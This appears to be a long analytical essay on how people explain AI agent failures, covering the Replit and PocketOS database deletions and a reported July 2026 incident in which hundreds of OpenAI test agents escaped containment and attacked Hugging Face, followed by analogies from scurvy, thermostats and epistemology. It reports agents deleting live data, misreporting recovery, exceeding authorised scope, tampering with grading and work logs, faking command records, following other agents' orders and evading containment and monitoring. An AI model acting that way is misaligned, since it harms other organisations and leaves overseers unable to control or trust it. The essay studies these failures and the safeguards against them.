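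Lemkin had already given the agent strict instructions. They didn't prevent the deletion, but they may have prevented other mistakes during more than 100 hours of work. Calmer wording might also help, because an angry exchange stays in the model's input and can affect what it generates next, though nobody seems to have tested this on a case like Replit's. Neither strict instructions nor calmer wording can guarantee that the agent will obey. Despite the attention given to the confession, Crane reached the same conclusion, writing that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

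Replit mainly changed the system around the agent. SaaStr reports that within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, a one-click restore, and a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. The agent would also get access to Replit's documentation, which would give it the information it lacked when it made the false statement about recovery.

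These changes appear to have lasted. Replit's *Development and production* now says that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while published apps normally use a separate one. Replit's *Data recovery* describes daily backups, which customers restore by typing "restore" to confirm. Tessl, a software company, reported that the read-only planning mode had been released. SaaStr's remaining complaint was that a planning mode doesn't truly enforce a code freeze.

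Railway made similar repairs after the PocketOS deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs using its older interface did not. Railway extended the delay to that interface. Crane had complained that every access key had full permissions. Abdelwahab replies that keys with fewer permissions existed, but admits that Railway's setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Both accounts support making the limited key the default.

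Abdelwahab also resorts to the autocomplete explanation, that "a next word predictor" will behave like one, but the 48-hour delay would work just as well without that explanation. Abdelwahab is too optimistic about another Railway product, which gives agents a fixed set of tools and supposedly makes it impossible for them to go rogue. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use.

Permissions don't fully explain the Replit deletion either. The app had only one database, so the agent could presumably have deleted the live data earlier in the nine days. Something else must explain the timing. A company that trains models needs to find that cause to make such commands rarer. Lemkin had less need to find it, because a separate database would have protected the live records whatever prompted the command.

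### Self-reports as leads

An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide what to test. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked is hard to check, but an engineer can look in the log for the empty query results it said it had just received. If the log confirms them, the engineer could restore a copy of the system to that moment and run the agent many times, with empty results in half the runs and normal results in the rest. If the agent deleted the database more often in the runs with empty results, they would be a likely cause, whether or not "panic" is a good word for what followed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for this kind of test before anyone blames a failure on what happened earlier in an agent's session. Investigators of human error can't run such a test because they can't return a person to the same moment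 with no memory of the first attempt.

An investigator can also check some of the claims in the PocketOS confession. The conversation would show whether anyone had asked the agent to delete the volume, and the record of its actions would show whether it had read Railway's documentation. Its claim to have guessed that the deletion would affect only staging is harder to verify. The assumption might appear in reasoning the agent wrote before the command. If not, investigators could rerun the task several times with a clear notice that the volume holds live data, and see whether the agent still deletes it. Motives that investigators infer from an agent's writing need the same kind of checking.

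Investigators need to read the log before the agent's own account, because self-reports leave out much of what an agent did. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone reading only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log. The reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction.

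Asking an agent to reconsider doesn't remove the need for a log either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 false or unsupported claims, including faulty technical explanations. It started from cases in which a user challenged an agent and the agent backed down. But backing down is also a self-report, and an agent might withdraw a claim that was true.

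After a deletion, the most urgent thing to check is whether the data can be recovered. Lemkin nearly gave up on recovering his data because of what the agent told him. At PocketOS, the misleading information came from ordinary software. The backups appeared unavailable on Railway's website after the deletion, although Railway kept emergency copies at another location. Before Railway recovered the database, PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding its customers' bookings from payment records and emails.

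## The Hugging Face break-in explained as rebellion or obedience

The agents that deleted databases at Replit and PocketOS each worked alone for one customer. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. People have since explained the break-in as rebellion, obedience, a security lapse, an attempt to steal test answers, or the work of humans alone.

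### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can attack software. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, broke into Hugging Face, and later gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

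OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

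Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. METR estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, which the test's developers did not intend. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. If difficulty had made no difference, about 22% would have.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. Their repairs happened to erase the board. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and within days the agents had built another one. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

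### Five explanations

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the break-in a "rogue AI incident", and Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) wrote of "rogue agents". The strongest version of this explanation is that the agents recognised a limit and crossed it anyway, and the evidence supports that much. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone.

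A rebellion would also involve aims opposed to OpenAI's, and probably some effort to hide from the people in charge. There is much less evidence for either. The agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. They worked hard to deceive the software they thought would grade them, but METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, though some agents did give malicious files innocent descriptions. The agents also observed some ethical limits. When one proposed emailing a stranger to ask for access to data, another vetoed this as social engineering, although the objecting agent played a leading part in the attack.

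The second explanation is that the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. Eryk Salvaggio argues in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that OpenAI removed the models' safeguards and asked them to hack, which made them "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" *There are no “rogue” AI agents* (Higgins, 2026) describes such behaviour as "unexpected—but not restricted" and suggests that OpenAI could simply have told its agents not to hack outside systems. Higgins was writing mainly about later disclosures that agents doing ordinary research had got into government databases.

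Obedience is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the instructions did not allow it. The agents were instructed to use only the assigned flaw and warned that any other method would fail the task. They knew about this rule, since they discussed it at length and looked for ways around it. A plainer ban on attacking outside companies might still have helped, but many agents had already concluded that the attack was out of bounds.

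The agents did obey each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorisation. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. OpenAI trains models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and one of its researchers suggested that this could explain why the agents accepted such orders. Testing that idea was outside METR's remit.

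Security specialists tended to blame the containment. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, Andrew Chipman of the security firm ProCircular argues that OpenAI should have physically separated the test from the public internet, since "Logical segregation was clearly not enough". Better isolation would almost certainly have protected Hugging Face, whatever the agents were trying to do. But weak isolation doesn't explain why so many agents kept looking for a way out, which developers also need to know.

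The fourth explanation was that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. This was OpenAI's first account, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had expected to find the same thing, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

By 9 July, two days before the main attack, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any of their tasks, so on that theory they should have had little reason to attack. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the scorer, the software that grades the test, would also check *how* each agent had obtained its flag. Many hoped to find information in Hugging Face's systems about how this check worked, so that they could fool it.

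OpenAI wasn't running the check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, but it acknowledges that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag, which fits METR's account better.

The last explanation is that software can't act by itself, so only people acted. Higgins writes that AI cannot "take independent actions", and Salvaggio attributes the incident to "human decision-making". Nobody at OpenAI selected Hugging Face as a target or assigned 700 agents to attack it, so this explanation is false if it means that a person chose each step. It is compatible with everything METR found if it means that only people and companies can be held responsible.

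| Explanation | What the evidence supports | What it misses | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents went rogue | They knowingly exceeded their task | They were still trying to pass OpenAI's test | Change the training |
| They did what they were told | OpenAI asked them to hack, and they took orders from each other | They understood that the attack was out of scope | Set clearer limits on tasks and on who can give orders |
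| Containment failed | Stronger isolation would have protected Hugging Face | Why they kept looking for a way out | Isolate and monitor the tests |
| They were stealing answers | Many did look for solutions | They could already generate the flags | Protect the answer keys |
| Only people acted | People set up the test and left it unmonitored | No person chose the target | Hold the company legally liable |

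Most of these explanations are compatible if each is treated as a partial cause. Training could have made agents persistent, impossible tasks could have given them a reason to cheat, and weak isolation could have let them reach Hugging Face. People at OpenAI made the decisions behind all three. The remedies are compatible too. But protecting the answer keys would probably have done little, since most agents in the attack were looking for something else.

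OpenAI later ran something close to an intervention test. It measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, with and without the standing instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. Adding them could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and software together, it's unclear which mattered more. OpenAI also doesn't name the model, which may not be the one mainly responsible for the attack, since the company had locked that one away. Still, a fixed urge to rebel is hard to reconcile with such a large difference, which shows how much the company's choices about the setup can matter.

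### How far the transcripts reveal a motive

METR's transcripts contain the reasoning that agents wrote as they worked. That makes the transcripts better evidence than the Replit agent's explanation of the deletion, which it wrote afterwards in reply to an accusing question. Written reasoning can still leave out things that influenced an action, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

METR studied the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. It had an AI model label every reason that appeared in their transcripts, so one agent could receive several labels.

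| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI model also labeled each agent with a main reason, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other agents' attempts for about 30%. These categories overlap because an agent might read an earlier attempt to learn how the scorer had judged it. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, so the figure of 97 is less precise than it looks.

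The agents' actions offer some independent support. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most activity on the board went into replacing the programs the agents had to attack with easier ones, altering the records of their own work, and tampering with the grading. If the agents had lacked only the answers, they would have had no use for any of this. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for the others. Before one such experiment, an agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."

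There are several reasons to be cautious about METR's analysis. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. A small share of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials and a false description was malicious and deceptive. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked the record of a command. The fakes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but more convincing ones would have been harder to find.

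The more serious gap is that METR couldn't experiment on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it and barred its own researchers from using it, so METR could read what the agents had written but could not change their circumstances. If someone reran the test and told half the agents exactly how the scorer worked, and only those agents stopped attacking outside systems, uncertainty about the scorer would be a likely cause of the attacks. The investigation also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. According to The Decoder, METR had said this was one of the central questions such investigations should answer.

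Readers on the forum LessWrong raised many of these problems when commenting on METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and controlled access to any future investigation. This reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. METR states that, apart from what the report notes, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions. It also admits that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of its decisions about the text. The report is the best available account of what the agents did, but it can't establish which part of their training led to it.

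### What OpenAI and governments did

OpenAI's changes addressed more than one explanation. To strengthen containment, it began building more isolated test environments and further restricting internet access. It also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which it now requires whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning training or evaluations. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had not been running on these tests. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

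OpenAI also changed how it trains its models. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents had begun to probe their surroundings for ways to cheat more often, and training had then reinforced this behaviour. New grading is meant to reward agents for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely. Other exercises teach them to distrust orders from agents that lack the authority to give them. These changes address the impossible tasks and the "GO" message more directly than a general instruction to behave would.

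The first changes did not end the problem. On 20 September, less than a month after publishing its findings, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI must support its safety claims with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence.

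Hugging Face tightened its defences so that a serious alert now reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state calls the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A court can judge that claim without deciding whether software can have intentions, because a company can be responsible for a foreseeable danger even if nobody ordered the harm.

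On 4 December, Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Commission had not yet announced a formal case. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission may first have to establish that the AI Act applies, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Calling the agents rogue or obedient wouldn't settle whether the exemption applies either.

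### The case against human-like language

In September 2026 the Associated Press (AP), whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, reminded journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told them to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) collected some of the angry replies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style guide should make such confident claims about metaphysics. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AIs "*clearly* think and understand", since they can solve famous mathematical problems.

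The best argument against human-like language is that it can obscure who is responsible. "The agents went rogue" makes the agents the subject of the sentence and doesn't mention the company. People use "rogue employee" in the same way, to separate an employer from what a worker did. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like terms in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers and the institutions that use their systems. In this case, "rogue" leaves out that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, ran them without its usual monitoring, and restarted the tests after a team had seen one of the warning signs.

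Human terms can also lead people to expect the wrong behaviour. Someone who hears that agents escaped may imagine that they wanted freedom, when most were trying to get a passing grade. "OH MY GOD!" in a transcript doesn't prove that an agent was excited, just as the Replit agent's use of "panicked" didn't prove that it had panicked. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that describing machines in terms of human motives and emotions can make them seem more threatening than they are.

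Even the number of agents can be misleading. Salvaggio points out that 1,200 agents are closer to one model run 1,200 times than to 1,200 separate minds. (There were two models, but one accounted for nearly all the agents.) Copies of a model may share the same weakness, so 700 agents joining an attack is not like 700 people independently deciding to join. The agents may all have made the same error, and one change to the training might correct most of them.

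Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, propose describing systems by their function and assigning agency to the people who use them. This is good advice for most sentences about chatbots, but it is harder to follow here because readers need to know whether an OpenAI employee ordered the break-in or the agents began it without an order. The two cases would need different remedies, and they would be difficult to tell apart if writers could describe only people as acting.

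*AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) reports that the stylebook's new entry on AI agents describes them as systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution. Under that description, a writer can say that an agent acted without implying that it felt something. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, says in Landymore's article that people routinely use words for mental states without meaning them literally. A chess player may say that a program wants to protect its queen, and the remark is useful if it helps predict the next move. "The agents wanted to know how the scorer worked" can be useful in the same way, because it suggests something to test. "The agents wanted to be free" leads to a different prediction, which METR's evidence doesn't support.

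The opposite slogan also has problems. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli calls these systems "autocomplete machines" and compares the agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. The comparison is meant to make the break-in seem less dramatic, but a child who can guess the password still gives the hotel a good reason to choose a stronger one.

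The phrase "only autocomplete" began as shorthand for how models learn from text, but it gives nobody a reason to expect what happened in July. The agents divided up their work, left notes for successors when they were running out of time, and kept going for days. At least 19 of them published cryptographic keys so that others could verify who had sent a message. A company that expected a text predictor to make isolated mistakes might check each agent's output separately and miss that they were working together. The phrase also can't explain OpenAI's hundredfold difference, since the model was predicting tokens with or without the extra instructions and software.

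Salvaggio avoids much of this problem while keeping the parrot metaphor. He calls the agents a "stochastic flock", but attributes their persistence to the rewards used in post-training and says their behavior is still worth worrying about. Techdirt rejects "rogue" as clickbait while reporting researchers' calls to slow AI development. Neither treats the break-in as harmless just because a machine did it. Cotra, who describes the agents in more human terms, was similarly concerned and called the incident "a major warning shot" on Planned Obsolescence.

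Either slogan could help a company in court. The company might argue that nobody could have predicted a rebellion, or that nobody had reason to expect a coordinated attack from autocomplete. The facts weaken both defences. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test without its usual monitoring, and many had tasks they couldn't complete. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on another company that nobody at OpenAI had ordered.

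## Whether right conclusions from wrong explanations hold in new cases

A company that thought its AI agents were unpredictable would have had good reason to watch them during a hacking test, even though unpredictability does little to explain the attack on Hugging Face. Similarly, people often rightly conclude that they shouldn't rely on an AI system unchecked, but for a reason that is false or covers only part of the cause, such as that the system is random, only autocomplete, or prone to hallucinate.

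Correcting a wrong explanation matters even when the advice based on it is sound, because the explanation affects how people apply the advice to cases nobody anticipated. The system may change or fail in a new way, so that the usual check no longer catches the problem, and someone with the wrong explanation won't see why the change matters. People may also discover that the explanation is false and abandon the precaution too. Both happened with the Royal Navy's cure for scurvy.

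### Lemons, limes and scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C, which people have to get from food. Sufferers' gums swell, their teeth loosen, and without treatment they die. Scurvy was once the leading cause of death on long voyages, when sailors lived for months on preserved food with little or no vitamin C.

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS Salisbury, began treating twelve sailors who had scurvy. They lay in the same part of the ship and ate the same diet, but Lind gave each pair a different remedy. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) quotes his account of the trial, and an EBSCO reference article summarises the results.

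| Remedy | Sour? | Result after six days |
|---|---|---|
| Cider | Slightly | Slight improvement |
| Elixir of vitriol, which contained sulphuric acid | Yes | No improvement |
| Vinegar | Yes | No improvement |
| Sea water | No | No improvement |
| Two oranges and a lemon a day | Yes | One man fit for duty, the other well enough to nurse the rest |
| A paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients, with barley water soured with tamarind | Yes | No improvement |

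Many people believed that acid cured scurvy, and Lind's trial tested that idea. If acid were the cure, the men who took vinegar or vitriol should have recovered as well as those who ate citrus fruit. Only two men took each remedy, but the difference in recovery was striking. According to BlueSci's *Forgotten Knowledge*, Lind noted that acids alone would not be enough, yet the belief that any acid could replace citrus remained popular.

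Lind had found a cure for scurvy without knowing what made it work. According to the James Lind Library, he didn't choose his remedies based on any theory of the disease. Because fresh fruit was hard to store on a long voyage, he recommended heating the juice in nearly boiling water for several hours to make a concentrate. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, and later observers could detect no benefit from the concentrate. His trial couldn't have revealed this, since he had tested only fresh fruit.

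The navy adopted lemon juice in 1795, giving each sailor an ounce a day after two weeks at sea. Haslar, a naval hospital, admitted 1,457 patients with scurvy in 1780 but only two from 1806 to 1810. At this stage, a captain could believe that the acid prevented scurvy and still protect his crew, because lemons contain both acid and vitamin C.

The theory that acid prevented scurvy began to matter in about 1860, when the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Idle Words (2010) attributes the decision mainly to colonial interests, since the limes came from British plantations. It also didn't help that people called the juice of either fruit "lime juice". The acidity theory removed an objection to the switch, though it didn't cause it. The limes were more acidic than lemons, so anyone who believed the theory would have expected them to work even better.

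*The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent against scurvy as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless. In one experiment, a monkey developed severe scurvy on a small daily ration of fresh lime juice, and the same amount of lemon juice cured it. The navy's lime juice wasn't fresh. It had stood in open tanks and passed through copper tubing, and both air and copper help destroy vitamin C.

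The scurvy remedy had stopped working, but for years hardly anyone noticed because steamships had shortened most voyages. Sailors usually reached fresh food before their bodies ran out of vitamin C, which takes months.

In 1875 George Nares led two ships towards the North Pole, and by the end of the first Arctic winter his crews were suffering badly from scurvy. Idle Words describes a sledge party in which two men fell ill within days of leaving the ship and half were sick within five weeks. Some men who had stayed on board and taken lime juice every day also became ill.

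An Admiralty committee blamed the early outbreak of scurvy on the lack of lime juice in the sledge parties' provisions, as a parliamentary question in Hansard shows. A speech in Hansard's *Navy Report of the Arctic Committee* criticised the ships' bad air and called the daily ounce of juice "scarcely sufficient". The committee's explanation doesn't fit the timing, because scurvy can take four to eight months to appear. Men who fell ill within days of leaving the ships must have been running short of vitamin C while they were still drinking lime juice on board.

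The navy's own records contained a better clue. HMS Investigator had spent two hard years in the Arctic from 1850 with remarkably little scurvy, and it had carried lemon juice. According to Chick, nobody made the connection until about 40 years after the Nares expedition.

*The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) still described lime juice's success against scurvy as "an article of medical faith", but some doctors had moved to a new theory, that tainted meat slowly poisoned people. Evidence for this came from an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s. Men who ate fresh bear meat stayed healthy without lime juice, while the ship's crew, who ate salted and canned meat, got scurvy despite taking lime juice every day. The real difference was vitamin C, which fresh meat contains and the preserved meat had lost. The expedition's doctor, Reginald Koettlitz, concluded that the benefit of foods supposed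 to prevent scurvy was "a delusion".

Koettlitz then went to the Antarctic with Robert Falcon Scott, whose medical staff inspected every can of food for signs of decay. The men got scurvy anyway and recovered on fresh seal meat and watercress. Scott decided the inspections had missed something and stopped trusting canned meat. For a long sledge journey, he had seal meat boiled repeatedly to make it lighter. The boiling destroyed its vitamin C, and all three men on the journey developed scurvy.

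Researchers resolved this confusion partly by luck. In 1907 the Norwegians Holst and Frolich reported in *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy* that guinea pigs fed only bread, groats and grain developed a disease closely resembling scurvy. Most animals make their own vitamin C, so many other species would not have developed it. Researchers could now add one food at a time to see which ones protected the animals. Fresh cabbage did, but drying vegetables greatly weakened their protective effect. Acid plays a minor role by helping to keep the vitamin from breaking down.

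The advice to drink lemon juice for scurvy was right, but the more general advice to drink sour juice worked only when the juice came from a fruit with enough vitamin C.

### The thermostat as a valve

Some wrong explanations are more useful than this. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two folk theories about thermostats. The thermostats in the study were switches that turned the furnace on when the room was colder than the setting and off when it was warm enough, and the furnace ran at one constant rate. Some people instead thought of the thermostat as a valve, and believed that a higher setting made the furnace produce heat faster. One man compared it to a car's gas pedal.

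Kempton estimated from a few small studies that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. In a study of 38 Welsh houses, 62% of residents thought turning the thermostat above its normal setting would warm a cold house faster.

People who hold the valve theory correctly conclude that turning the heating down at night saves fuel, which lowers their bills. They reason that the dial controls a flow, so a lower setting must use less. One woman said her husband, who thought of the thermostat as a switch, disagreed. He argued that the furnace would burn even more fuel in the morning to warm up the house and everything in it.

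The husband had the right theory of the thermostat but had left out the heat that escapes through the walls:

heat lost per hour = k × (indoor temperature − outdoor temperature)

Here *k* depends on how well insulated the house is. If it is 0°C outside, a house at 15°C loses 25% less heat per hour than one at 20°C. The extra fuel burned in the morning only replaces heat that the house lost as it cooled, when the furnace ran less. The household therefore uses less fuel over the whole night.

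Kempton worried that converting everyone to the switch theory might increase energy use, because some people would then make the husband's mistake. But the evidence that the valve theory saves energy is weak. Kempton relied on "some interviews" and did not measure whether people who held the theory used less fuel. They may also waste fuel by turning the dial up high to get warm quickly and forgetting to turn it down. A theory can also affect energy use only if people adjust the dial. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* found that in 24.5% of 47 flats, residents rarely or never adjusted their heating controls.

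Different equipment can also spoil the valve theory's good advice. Some heat pumps switch on a less efficient electric heater when someone raises the setting by several degrees at once, which can cancel much of the overnight saving. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a valve has no reason to expect this. (Neither does someone who knows only that it is a switch.)

### The miscounted audience

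In 1963 Edmund Gettier raised a related problem when he challenged the idea that a true belief held for good reasons is always knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he had good reasons for it, but most philosophers agree that he didn't know it, because it was true by luck.

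Ted Warfield's *Knowledge from Falsehood* (2005) argues that people can gain knowledge by reasoning from a false belief. In one example, a speaker counts 53 people in the audience and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. There are only 52 people, because one person changed seats and the speaker counted them twice. The speaker still seems to know that there are enough handouts.

*Knowledge Despite Falsehood* replies that the false number isn't essential. The speaker also has good evidence for the true claim that there are roughly 53 people, which is enough to support the conclusion. Similarly, a person whose watch is slightly wrong can still know that it is about 3 pm, and therefore that they aren't late for an evening meeting.

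Philosophers still disagree about whether the speaker's knowledge comes from the falsehood or exists in spite of it. Either way, the speaker still has good reason to think that 100 handouts are enough after learning that the number is 52, not 53. But Smith has no reason left to believe anything about the successful candidate's coins once he learns that Jones won't get the job.

A wrong premise therefore does little harm when the conclusion would still hold after the premise was corrected. The conclusion has to hold wherever people will use it, and those cases may differ greatly from the ones where they first reached it. "Give sailors lemon juice" still holds when vitamin C replaces acidity as the explanation, but "give them the most acidic juice" doesn't. "Turn the heating down at night" holds in a house with an ordinary furnace but may not in one with a heat pump.

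What replaces the wrong explanation also matters. The doctors who blamed scurvy on tainted meat had replaced one false theory with another, and some of them gave up on citrus, which the true explanation would have supported. They could have kept using it without knowing the true explanation, because the drop in scurvy cases at Haslar was good evidence for lemon juice whatever the cause of the disease.

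### Three explanations and four failures

People who call AI random, only autocomplete or prone to hallucination usually give similar advice, to check its work, but how they check it depends on the explanation. Someone who blames randomness might run the system several times, while someone who has heard about hallucinations might look up the facts it states. The table compares these habits with four kinds of failure. Its entries are judgements about what a sensible person would do given each explanation, since nobody appears to have tested all the combinations.

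| Failure | "It's random" | "It's only autocomplete" | "It hallucinates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying answers | **Useful:** run it many times before trusting it | **Little use:** gives no reason to ask twice | **Partly useful:** check the facts in each answer |
| Fabricated facts | **Partly useful:** asking again exposes a fabrication only if it changes | **Useful:** check claims against a source | **Useful:** look up every name and citation |
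| Injected instructions | **Partly useful:** limit what it can do, but expect accidents rather than attacks | **Little use:** reading its text won't stop it sending an email | **Little use:** a malicious email may contain no false facts |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | **Partly useful:** keep backups and restrict access | **Little use:** gives no reason to expect it to act | **Little use:** an agent can have its facts right and still exceed its authority |

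The autocomplete and hallucination explanations both lead people to check text, which works well for fabricated facts. A lawyer who looks up a case before filing a brief will catch a fake one, whatever caused it. But an agent may act before anybody reads what it wrote. If an email assistant has already sent the owner's tax documents to a stranger, checking its summary for errors can't prevent the disclosure.

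The belief that AI failures are random is a somewhat better guide to using agents, because few people would let a system they consider random delete a database. But it is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker, who can keep sending malicious emails until one works. Running the assistant on ordinary email a thousand times wouldn't reveal this risk, because nobody would be trying to trick it.

The advice "don't rely on it unchecked" is correct in every row, but it is too vague to protect anyone until somebody decides what to check and when. Some specific precautions still hold after all three explanations are corrected. For example, removing an assistant's power to send messages before it reads outside email works even if the model obeys the attacker. Setting the temperature to zero, like the lime juice, deals with one thing that people associate with the problem but leaves the tendency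 to fabricate in place.

People can also abandon a good precaution when the reason given for it no longer applies. Europe's draft Annex 22 keeps language models out of critical work in medicines factories because their answers vary. A factory that excludes them only for that reason has no grounds to keep doing so once a supplier makes the answers repeatable.

### What a short video can change

Someone might still defend a wrong explanation if it makes people more careful. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a description of AI can change what people believe and do. In November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines,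 tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. The videos had the same narrator, introduction and explanation of how models learn from data.

Participants then rated how much language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The groups differed in their ratings of thinking and emotion, but not of bodily capacities such as feeling tired. The companion group's average was still higher when the researchers left out five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so people weren't only repeating what they had heard.

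The machine and tool videos didn't lower these ratings compared with no video, but they did make people more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted. The tool group also trusted its output more than the companion group did, with averages of 4.77 and 4.31. Calling AI "just a tool" may therefore encourage people to rely on it more than calling it a companion does.

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a follow-up with 604 new participants to see whether the videos also affected behaviour. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, after reading a response that the researchers had prepared and attributed to a fictional AI system called Theta. Some responses were correct and some weren't, and some contradicted themselves. One stated that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there was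 completely banned.

The companion video again raised people's ratings of AI's mental capacities, but the choice of video made no significant difference to how often they gave the same answer as Theta:

| Video | Agreement with Theta, all responses |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machines | 75.1% |
| Tools | 74.4% |
| Companions | 76.6% |

The machine video did have a narrower effect, a larger drop in agreement when Theta contradicted itself. Across all the groups, agreement fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones. In the machine group, it fell from 87% to 57%. Presenting AI as a machine may have made people more alert to contradictions.

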